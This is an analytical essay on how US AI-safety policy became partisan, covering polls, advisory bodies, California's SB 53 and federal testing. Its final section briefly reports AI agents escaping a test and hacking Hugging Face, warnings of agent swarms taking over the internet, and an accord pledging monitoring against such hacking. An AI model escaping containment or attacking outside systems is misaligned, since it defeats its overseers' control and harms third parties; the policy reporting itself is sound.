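Republicans and Democrats differ most when a poll question names the regulator. In March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, Pew Research Center asked 3,605 adults whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the United States and about a third trusted the European Union. Among Democrats, 36% trusted the United States and 54% trusted the EU. Majorities in both parties distrusted China.

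These answers probably reflect who was in office more than people's views of AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) compared a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026 with answers from 2024, when Biden was president.

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
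| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Republicans had been 16 points more sceptical of the government than Democrats, and two years later they were 13 points less sceptical. Supporters of each party trust the government more when their party holds the White House. Democrats may have grown more distrustful partly because the administration had dismantled Biden's approach and opposed regulation. But approval of the government's record is unlikely to be the main reason Republicans' confidence grew, since most Republicans in the Annenberg survey, which began the same week, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

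A party gap also opened in opinion of AI companies in 2025, although their ownership had not changed. Voters may have come to associate the companies with the administration. DiGiuseppe and Robison drew on the same suspicion when they told Democrats about Altman's donation to Trump's inaugural fund.

If trust in the regulator shifts from one party's supporters to the other's after each election, people who listen to a federal expert body's risk assessment under one president may ignore the same assessment under the next. However, neither Pew question mentioned experts, and people may trust a scientific panel more than the government that appoints it.

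Neither party yet has the kind of advantage with voters on AI that parties have on immigration or taxes. When Fox News (2026) asked voters in April which party would handle AI better, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. In the first Annenberg survey, 24% of respondents thought Trump and Kamala Harris, the Democrat he beat in 2024, would do about the same job of handling AI, compared with 7% for immigration.

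Even after Trump's statements, about four in ten people told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on AI. Only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought their own party was better equipped to deal with it.

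## American advisory bodies designed to be bipartisan or non-partisan

Americans tend to trust the government's handling of AI more when their own party is in power, so an advisory body meant to outlast an election has to avoid appearing partisan. The best-known body designed this way predates modern AI, and Congress eventually closed it.

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to study the consequences of new technologies, so that lawmakers would not depend entirely on the president's departments for advice. Six Democrats and six Republicans sat on its board. In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, the political scientist Bimber treats the office's neutrality as a survival strategy. A president's adviser can gain influence through loyalty to one employer, but an agency of Congress serves hundreds of members from two parties, and the current minority may control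 its budget after the next election.

Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) describes how the office came to adopt this strategy. One director lasted less than a year because Congress disliked where he was taking it. His successor, John Gibbons, kept the office out of controversy and had it mainly supply information. In 1991 a joint project of the American Enterprise Institute and Brookings found that members of both parties considered the office highly credible, largely because it avoided firm stands on policy.

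Four years later Congress stopped funding OTA. Republicans had just won both chambers and wanted to cut Congress's own spending. Bimber found that OTA had a less formal role in making policy than Congress's other support agencies, which survived. The budget process depends on the Congressional Budget Office's estimates of what bills will cost, for example, while no committee needed an OTA report to pass a bill. The budget office also tries to be neutral, so neutrality alone can't explain why OTA closed, but it did little to give anyone a strong reason to save the agency.

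Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) gives a different account, in which the office was known for bold pronouncements and fell victim to a political grudge. Some conservatives had resented its sceptical reports on President Reagan's missile defence plans. Both accounts could be right, because an agency can be credible to most members of Congress and still have a few determined enemies. Congress now gets technology assessments from a newer office inside the Government Accountability Office, its auditing agency. Washington Monthly expects that office to grow only if committees come to rely on it.

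### What each method of neutrality costs

Giving each party the same number of seats is the most visible safeguard against partisanship. When the House of Representatives set up a task force on AI in February 2024, the Republican Speaker and the Democratic leader each appointed 12 members (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, 2024). Neither party could easily dismiss the result as the other's work, but either party's members could block whatever they disliked. The leaders chose members to represent the main committees, not for their knowledge of AI. Claims Journal (2024) reported that the members turned to more than 100 outside specialists for expertise.

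Co-chairs from both parties give a report a defender on each side, but they also make it dependent on particular people. The National Security Commission on AI owed much to two members of Congress, Democrat Jim Langevin and Republican Elise Stefanik, who led the effort to create it and then promoted its recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Reps. Langevin, Stefanik Incorporating AI Recommendations, Growing Workforce in FY 2022 NDAA*. Langevin left Congress in January 2023. When the House task force released its report, its Republican chair, Jay Obernolte, said the group's future was unclear, according to NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations*.

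OTA offered options instead of recommendations, so its experts did not have to take sides on a bill. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the work of a California expert group, takes a milder version of this approach. It recommends principles but "does not argue for or against any particular piece of legislation". Politicians and lobbyists can still claim the experts' support. Backers of the AI bill that followed called the report its foundation. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association that opposed the bill, complained that a draft of the bill singled out models by the cost of the computing used to train them, and the report had also criticised relying on that kind of measure.

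Disclosing funding and other interests lets readers judge whether these influenced a report. The California group noted that some of its authors had also written a federal proposal that the report built on. It also argued that when outside experts test an AI model, the public should know whether the developer is paying them. However, DiGiuseppe and Robison's results suggest that a think tank that names a partisan donor may lose some readers. Hiding the donor is probably riskier, since Zhang found that *Nature* lost the most trust among Trump supporters who were surprised by its endorsement. Neither experiment tested funding disclosure itself.

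A body can also leave out the topics most likely to divide its members or readers. The California report did not cover AI's effects on jobs or the environmental effects of data centres, and presented this as keeping to the governor's request. This made the report easier to finish and harder to attack. But jobs and data centres are among the AI issues that Americans feel most directly, so people who care about them had less reason to support the report.

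### Three federal bodies compared with California's

Four bodies that advised American governments on AI used these methods in different combinations.

| Body | Who appointed it | How it framed risk | What it left out | What governments adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI, 2018–2021 | Senior members of congressional committees from both parties, and two cabinet secretaries | Competition with authoritarian states | General safety rules for AI companies | Many recommendations, through annual defence laws |
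| Senate AI working group, 2023–2024 | The Democratic majority leader, who led it with another Democrat and two Republicans | Innovation first, with risks for committees to study | Detailed duties for developers | No general AI law |
| House AI task force, 2024 | The leaders of both parties, 12 members each | Innovation, and harms to be handled sector by sector | A chapter on catastrophic risk | No general AI law |
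| California working group, 2024–2025 | The Democratic governor, who asked three academic and policy leaders | Large benefits alongside severe and possibly irreversible harms | Jobs, data centres and verdicts on particular bills | Much of a 2025 state law |

The national security commission had the most success in Washington. Congress created it in the defence act for 2019 as an independent body with members from industry, academia and civil society, as HFES's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) Releases Final Report and Recommendations* (2021) explains. Its chairman, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, told Congress that the United States must offer a "democratic" model of AI in the face of "digital authoritarianism", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021). The commission also argued that public trust in security agencies' use of AI depended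 on respect for privacy and civil rights. It therefore framed a concern more often associated with Democrats in terms that appealed to both parties.

In 2020 NSCAI said it would release recommendations every quarter rather than wait for its final report, because the timetables for that year's defence bill and budget gave it a chance to contribute. OTA had no comparable place in lawmaking. The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* quotes the commission's former spokesperson as saying lawmakers put 19 of its recommendations into the 2021 defence act. The commissioners approved the final report unanimously in March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). Langevin and Stefanik then proposed 11 amendments based on the report, and a House committee adopted them by voice vote, according to Vote Smart's *Langevin, Stefanik Amendments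 on Artificial Intelligence and National Security*.

Congress also made it harder for the Pentagon to ignore the commission. According to a summary of the 2022 defence act by Stanford HAI, a university research institute, the defence secretary had to state whether the department would implement each recommendation and give either a plan or a reason for refusing. The commission's work thus kept its support after the presidency and the Senate changed hands in January 2021.

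Much of that success probably came from the subject. Members of both parties already wanted a stronger military, and Congress passes a defence act every year, so a sponsor can attach small proposals to a bill that is almost certain to become law. The 19 adopted recommendations included evaluating recruits' computational thinking and training human resources staff to develop AI talent. Few companies would spend money to fight measures like those. The commission's record shows that experts can win bipartisan support for building up AI, which is very different from limiting it.

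### Agreement among politicians in Congress

The Senate and House bodies consisted of politicians who consulted experts, so their reports are better evidence of what the parties could agree on than of how dangerous AI is. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) describes how the four senators held nine forums with more than 150 experts in the autumn of 2023. There was also a classified briefing on AI for all senators. This work led to a 31-page "roadmap" for Senate committees in May 2024.

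FedScoop's *Government AI funding among priorities in Senate working group roadmap* reports that the senators presented several of the roadmap's topics as areas of consensus, including more federal research funding. The roadmap, the Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), set a target of at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defence, a figure it took from the national security commission. This is an endorsement rather than a budget on the ladder of uptake, because the roadmap only "encourages" the executive branch and the Senate's spending committee to work towards that level.

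The wording was even more cautious on regulation. IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap* found few calls for explicit safeguards. The senators mostly asked committees to examine how existing rules might apply to AI, though they also supported a federal privacy law. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected mostly negative reactions, though some in industry, such as the head of IBM, praised the roadmap.

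The House task force produced a much longer report in December 2024, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters. The law firm DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* calls it a consensus product. Under the report's sectoral approach, each industry's regulator oversees AI in that industry, so a medical regulator would deal with AI in hospitals. This approach suits biased hiring software or faulty medical devices better than a general-purpose model that could help with either a cyber-attack or a biological weapon.

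The bipartisan House task force's principles included both promoting innovation and protecting people from AI's harms, according to Steptoe's *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, said in *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024) that the findings closely matched its own position. This may mean that the task force had found a sensible middle ground, or that opponents of strong regulation had little to fear from it.

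Neither report led to a general AI law, and the main federal bills on advanced AI were still pending in late 2026. Congress might have done no more if the reports had proposed strict rules. Different parties controlled the House and Senate in 2024, so such rules would have had little chance of becoming law that year.

### California's veto, report and law

California has the clearest record of an expert assessment of AI risk leading to legislation. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols before training, build in a way to shut models down, and submit to outside audits. It would also have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a state board to oversee the industry. Developers would have been liable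 in some circumstances, and many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed the bill (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*).

Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He had three main objections: the bill selected models by their cost and the computing power used to train them, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous; it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting; and any California law on the subject "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Wiener called the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" in a statement included in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode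 Justice and Economic Security California Action, 2024).

The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that Newsom announced that same day that he had enlisted experts to help the state. He asked three people to lead the study: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment and a former justice of the state's supreme court. One politician had chosen all three, and Li had publicly criticised SB 1047. The group could not claim to be bipartisan, so its neutrality had to come from its members' standing and its procedure.

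The contributors wrote as individuals, not for their institutions. Outside reviewers of the draft included Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts many predictions of AI catastrophe. The group published the draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 comments. Academia, business and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of them. The final report followed on June 17.

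Bommasani and colleagues drew their account of the dangers from an international scientific report led by Bengio. There was already clear evidence of scams, child sexual abuse images, bias and privacy violations. The evidence on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of human control was unclear but growing, and it grew further while the group was revising its draft. In April 2025, for instance, OpenAI reported that its models were close to able to help novices create known biological threats.

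The report's motto was "trust but verify", a phrase Reagan had made famous in arms control talks with the Soviet Union. To explain why verification mattered, the report cited tobacco firms that suppressed independent research and energy companies that knew more about climate change than they told the public. It stated that it was not accusing AI companies of the same motives. Its proposals focused on making companies disclose more, which would produce the evidence that later rules would need.

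Wiener used the report to shape SB 53, a new bill introduced in January 2025. Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after the veto. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) cites the working group twice in its opening findings and repeats some of the report's principles almost word for word, but the duties it imposes follow the report less consistently.

| Advice in the report | What SB 53 requires | Match |
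|---|---|---|
| Companies should disclose how they assess and reduce risks | Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it | Close |
| Companies should disclose tests done before a model's release | Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators | Close |
| Independent experts should assess models, with legal protection for doing so | Developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but need not use any | Weak |
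| Whistleblowers should have protection even when a dangerous act breaks no law | Developers may not punish safety staff who report a catastrophic danger | Partial, since contractors are not covered |
| Incident reports should be compulsory for developers and voluntary for users | Developers must report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and the public may report too | Close |
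| Thresholds should not rest on computing power alone and should be easy to update | The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, adds duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue, and orders a yearly review | Partial |
| Companies should disclose where training data comes from and how people use their models | Nothing on either, though another state law covers training data | None |

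The report names three key instruments for increasing transparency: whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public-facing information sharing. The corresponding finding in SB 53 uses nearly the same sentence but omits third-party evaluations. Newsom later signed SB 813, which sets up a voluntary system of independent assessments. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, presents the bill as carrying out another of the panel's main recommendations.

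### How much of SB 53 the report explains

A match between advice and law does not prove that the advice caused the law. SB 1047 had already contained whistleblower protections, incident reporting and a plan for a public computing cluster, all of which returned in SB 53. The working group did not propose the cluster, so that provision clearly came from elsewhere.

The strongest sign of the report's influence is in SB 53's yearly review. The report listed three practical tests for a threshold: how early a developer can know that it applies, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. SB 53 requires the state's technology department to consider nearly the same three when it recommends changes, so the list probably came from the report.

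The legislature was already willing to pass a stronger bill in 2024, so the main question is why Newsom signed this one. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) calls the law "responsive to the recommendations", and the three leaders of the working group said it moved the state towards the principles in their report. But Newsom had good reason to credit a report he had commissioned, whatever his motives for signing.

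Two of his three objections to SB 1047 also apply to SB 53. The new law still selects models by computing power and ignores whether a model is used in a high-risk setting. But it places a lighter burden on companies. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) describes the bill as narrower and focused on transparency, without standards for how safe a model must be. The bill dropped the audits, the power to stop a release and the oversight board. Its supporters told legislators that its demands were minimal compared with what large developers already did voluntarily.

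Industry was also less united. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while trade groups such as TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it. The headline of KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* suggests the industry got much of what it wanted. But some large companies put millions into a late campaign against the bill, according to Government Technology's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*.

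Newsom probably accepted the bill more because its duties were weaker than because of the report. But the report may have helped to weaken those duties by giving Wiener a respectable reason to settle for disclosure. It also let Newsom sign an AI safety law without admitting that the veto had been a mistake. This combines instrumental use of research, in the details of the law, with symbolic use, in the decision to sign.

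Despite expert backing, the final vote in the state senate probably split close to party lines. The senate had passed the first version 37 to 0 in May 2025, before the final report and before the lower house, the Assembly, added the main duties for developers. When the bill came back in September, the vote was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Democrats held 30 of the 40 seats. In the Assembly, at least one Republican, Diane Dixon, was among the 59 members who voted in favour, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Both of the bill's sponsors were Democrats.

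### The argument over bipartisan strategy

Some AI safety advocates in Washington argue that their movement should endorse a bill only if it has sponsors from both parties. Their main cautionary example is Biden's 2023 executive order, which needed no Republican votes and which Trump revoked. They think that working through a Democratic president tied a previously fairly neutral issue to his party and made later laws harder to pass. Their best positive example is the national security commission. A Democrat and a Republican promoted its recommendations together, and Congress kept adopting them after the presidency changed parties.

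Others in the same movement reply that Congress was unlikely to act soon, so an order that drew attention to safety testing was worth having even if it didn't last. If AI is advancing quickly, a few years of testing might matter more than a permanent law that arrives too late. They also doubt that Republican opposition is as fixed as the warning implies, since some Republicans in Congress later backed protections for AI whistleblowers.

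Another objection is that seeking agreement produces weak measures. Civil rights, technology and labour groups called the Senate roadmap inadequate to the risks, according to The Hill's *Advocates warn Schumer’s AI ‘roadmap’ doesn’t go far enough*. Frazier (2024), in *The Road to Regulating AI*, noted criticism of the roadmap's focus on innovation and lack of detail. SB 53 also supports this objection, because its sponsors, who came from one party, produced enforceable duties with fines of up to $1 million per violation, while two bipartisan groups in Congress produced reports.

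Critics who dislike regulation also thought the roadmap concealed disagreement. In *Senate AI Working Group’s Roadmap Leaves Many Questions Unanswered*, the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute saw a "lack of consensus" on how to govern AI. In *Senate's AI Roadmap Released*, the libertarian magazine Reason welcomed the absence of new rules and observed that the parties did agree on spending. When opponents on both sides read a consensus document this way, the consensus is probably thin. The consensus behind Illinois's 2019 law on AI in job interviews may also have been thin.

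These examples don't settle the argument, because the bodies worked under different rules and on different subjects. Democrats in California can pass most laws without Republican votes. In the US Senate, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, so a federal safety law almost always needs support from both parties. A president can issue an executive order without Congress, but the next president can revoke it the same way.

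## How AI safety experts in Washington came to be seen as partisan

The advocates who regret Biden's executive order are right that AI safety was a fairly neutral subject at first. In the spring of 2023, The Atlantic's *Where's the AI Culture War?* described AI as "strikingly nonpartisan", and two House Democrats who followed it closely, Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, agreed that it had not polarised. The White House press secretary laughed off a reporter's question about whether AI threatened human existence.

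Lilliana Mason, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told the magazine that issues become political mainly because of what leaders say about them. The party gap over COVID-19, for example, opened as Republicans played the virus down. Beyer worried more that AI companies might fight regulation by giving heavily to one party. Both factors turned out to matter, but the experts' partisan reputation began with a dispute over who was paying them.

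### Who paid the experts

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an article about Open Philanthropy. The foundation gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how giving can do the most good and that takes existential risk very seriously. In 2022 Open Philanthropy had effectively created the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays technology specialists to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Horizon fellows worked for the Democratic senators Martin Heinrich and Richard Blumenthal and the Republican senators Mike Rounds and Todd Young.

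Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, one of the academic critics whom Politico interviewed, feared that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from harms AI was already causing. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the Biden White House's blueprint for an AI bill of rights, called the warnings "speculative science fiction". Both thought that licensing AI developers, which several experts in the network favoured, would protect the biggest companies from competition. Moskovitz had been an early investor in one of those companies, Anthropic, and RAND's president, Jason Matheny, sat on a trust that helps oversee it.

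| Organisation | Money from Open Philanthropy | Its reply |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Nearly $3 million for the first fellows | It pursues no particular policy, doesn't screen applicants for belief in long-term risks and doesn't direct fellows to particular offices in Congress |
| RAND | $15.5 million in April and May 2023, for AI and biosecurity | Strict rules stop any funder from influencing its analysis |
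| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | $97 million between 2019 and 2021 | It has complete discretion over its research and recommendations |
| Center for a New American Security | Several grants | It takes no institutional positions and accepts money from many sources |

Open Philanthropy answered that it also funded people who did not share its fears and that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies more than start-ups. Moskovitz promised to give away any profit from Anthropic.

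These replies mostly deny that the funder dictates conclusions, but a foundation can change a debate by paying for more people who already share its worries. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) made the same point about donors in general. The evidence on Horizon's selection of fellows is mixed. In 2022 Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

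A lack of openness made the suspicion worse. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of another philanthropic network. He said that about 40 congressional staff from both parties had already seen it, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the document was not yet final. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

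But the dispute did not yet divide Democrats from Republicans. When Alstott and others testified to a Senate panel that September, Mitt Romney, a Republican, said they had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

### RAND and the 2023 executive order

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. Its fourth section dealt with safety and led to a new requirement for companies whose models posed risks to national security. They had to give the government "vital information", including safety test results, before releasing a model, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024). The Commerce Department based the requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct parts of the economy. Industry groups objected that government reviews would slow innovation.

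That December, Politico reported that RAND had helped draft the order. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) summarised the story and included a reply from RAND's spokesman, who described this kind of advice as part of RAND's usual work of doing and sharing research.

The first objection from Congress came from both parties. The order had led to a new AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. On December 14, three Democrats and three Republicans who led the House Science Committee and two of its subcommittees wrote to NIST about the institute's research funding, according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office. They told the agency to hold AI safety research to the same scientific standards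 as other federal research. Politico connected the letter to RAND in *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. NIST answered that it was exploring a competitive process for choosing research partners.

The lawmakers were not attacking the institute itself. In February 2024, three of the six signed a request for another $10 million for it, which also had three Democratic and three Republican signatures (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024).

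Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, turned these suspicions into a partisan argument. In a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), sent less than two months before the presidential election, he wrote that the order contained all six policies Alstott had recommended to the Senate. Cruz called NIST's safety standards "woke" and connected the order to what Republicans saw as a campaign to censor social media. He also wrote that the leaders of the organisations and companies involved were funding Kamala Harris's campaign, and he demanded the names of everyone at RAND who had worked on the order.

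The evidence supports part of this. Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* (2025) reports that RAND later confirmed its researchers gave "technical expertise and analysis" for the order when policymakers asked for it, but said that Matheny had "no role". The censorship charge has weaker support. Cruz cited RAND's research on misinformation for the Department of Homeland Security and its discussion of rules for content moderation, but these do not show that the order's safety tests were meant to control speech.

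But the way the Biden administration framed AI risk made the charge easier to believe. At the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley in England, Harris named misinformation among the great threats to democracy, and the order listed disinformation and bias alongside risks to national security. Republicans who already saw the fight against misinformation as an attack on conservatives could reject the national security concerns along with the rest. A narrower order about weapons and cyber-attacks would have given Cruz less to criticize, although RAND's funding would still have been an issue.

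Cruz also repeated a complaint that Raji and Venkatasubramanian had made from the opposite side of the debate, that AI rules would protect established companies. Everything he added to that charge made it partisan, and the experts' careers and donors helped make it so. Matheny had worked in Biden's White House, where he recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy, and Moskovitz had once pledged $20 million to help defeat Trump. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule, had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and had entered government under a law that Trump had also used to hire AI experts.

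### What Trump stopped and what he renamed

After Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, his administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The change came a few months after Britain dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute. According to The Daily Signal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", but that the centre would make sure AI systems met national security standards. Federal safety testing continued, although the first half of his statement, taken alone, suggests it had ended.

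| Federal work on AI safety | Under Biden | Under Trump | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting of safety tests | Compulsory for some developers from January 2024 | Trump revoked the order behind it | Stopped |
| Testing body | AI Safety Institute | CAISI | Renamed, with a security remit |
| Agreements to test models | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in 2026 | Expanded |
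| Access before release | Under the 2024 agreements | Up to 30 days for any developer that opts in, from June 2026 | Expanded, still voluntary |

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Fortune (2026). The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* lists the companies with agreements. Trump's June 2026 order told the National Security Agency and other bodies to build a classified test to decide which models qualify for review. The order shortened the review period from the 90 days in an earlier draft and ruled out compulsory licensing, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* explains.

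Companies may not feel entirely free to refuse. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued. A policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute warned that the new system could be used against companies in conflict with the administration.

The security frame may have kept the institute alive for a year, but a demonstration of what AI could do seems to have enlarged its work. The frame had supporters in both parties. In May 2025, while the institute still had its old name, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House China Committee (2025) asked Lutnick to expand its role, citing the threat from China. But the expansion came only after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that had found thousands of unknown software flaws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026)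 describes a remarkable shift among Trump officials after that announcement, following months in which they had dismissed such dangers.

The experts fared worse than the testing. A former defence official told Fox News in September 2025 that Matheny had spread an "AI-doomerism worldview" through government. Two months later David Sacks, Trump's chief adviser on AI, blamed public hostility to AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). In April 2026 the administration changed its plan to have a former Anthropic researcher direct CAISI (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The researcher may have lost the job because of the connection to Anthropic, even though CAISI continued to test the company's models.

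RAND responded by changing its emphasis. Its spokesperson told Fox News that "existential threat" was "not the lens" through which RAND approached AI, and that much of its work served Trump's AI plan, including research on secure data centres and biosecurity. But RAND kept its old funder. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, had made another gift of $6 million for Matheny to spend as he saw fit, and he used it for RAND's centre on technology and security.

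### September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI software. Washington was therefore already nervous when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8. Four days later, Dario Amodei published an essay asking companies to slow down together. Amodei warned that within six to twelve months, swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the internet, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, agreed that development should slow.

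*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that on September 14 Trump called AI doom a hoax, grouped it with the Russia investigation, climate change and his own impeachments, and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. He was responding mostly to company heads and researchers, including Musk, who had spent heavily to elect him. Trump applied the party label himself, regardless of who was giving the warning.

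Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". But if regulation would ruin these companies, their leaders are speaking against their own interests, and their warning should count for more.

Vice President JD Vance's argument was more consistent. He told reporters that there were "obviously risks to AI", but that companies begging for regulation seemed "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). Sacks, who had by then left his post as AI czar, spoke of "regulatory capture", in which established firms shape the rules to keep out newer rivals. Listeners have reason to discount warnings from companies that would gain from such rules. Vance also said that if the companies were building Frankenstein's monster, they should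 stop, according to Antena 3's *„Dacă tot creați monstrul lui Frankenstein, opriți-vă”*, a Romanian account of a Guardian report.

The capture theory explains some of the warnings better than others. It could apply to Amodei and Altman, but a researcher who resigns in protest gains no protection from competitors. It also doesn't fit the Hugging Face attack, which happened regardless of anyone's motives.

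Several Republicans in Congress took the risks seriously in public. Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal demanded a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess AI systems, writing that rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger to computer networks (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Erin Houchin of Indiana had already said in July that the escape of an AI system should not "stay behind closed doors", in a statement published by Rep. Trahan's office. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, and Ted Cruz among those reviving an AI safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

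*Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn't. Guess who's winning*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Cruz's advice to companies that might be about to destroy the world was "how about, don't". Two years earlier, he had attacked RAND for its part in Biden's order. A politician can reject experts as partisan and later support action on the danger they described, especially after an incident that is easy to understand.

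None of this moved the House. Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation, and members left for a six-week recess before the midterm elections.

### The White House accord

On September 29, fifteen days after the hoax posts, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its terms. Each company promised four layers of control:

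1. Monitor its models during training and use for dangers such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical threats, and make sure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them too.
4. Name an independent committee of its board to oversee all of this.

These steps are close to what many AI safety experts had asked for, but the accord is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility. According to the text of the accord, it may later make sense to turn the steps into law.

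The president thus adopted several of the experts' measures without accepting their account of the risk. A change in language made this easier. On the same day, he ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a term that presents the technology as an American triumph. Trump could then sign a one-page accord on making that technology trustworthy without conceding anything to the people he had accused of a hoax. The companies may have signed less because of the wording than because the accord spared them tougher rules.

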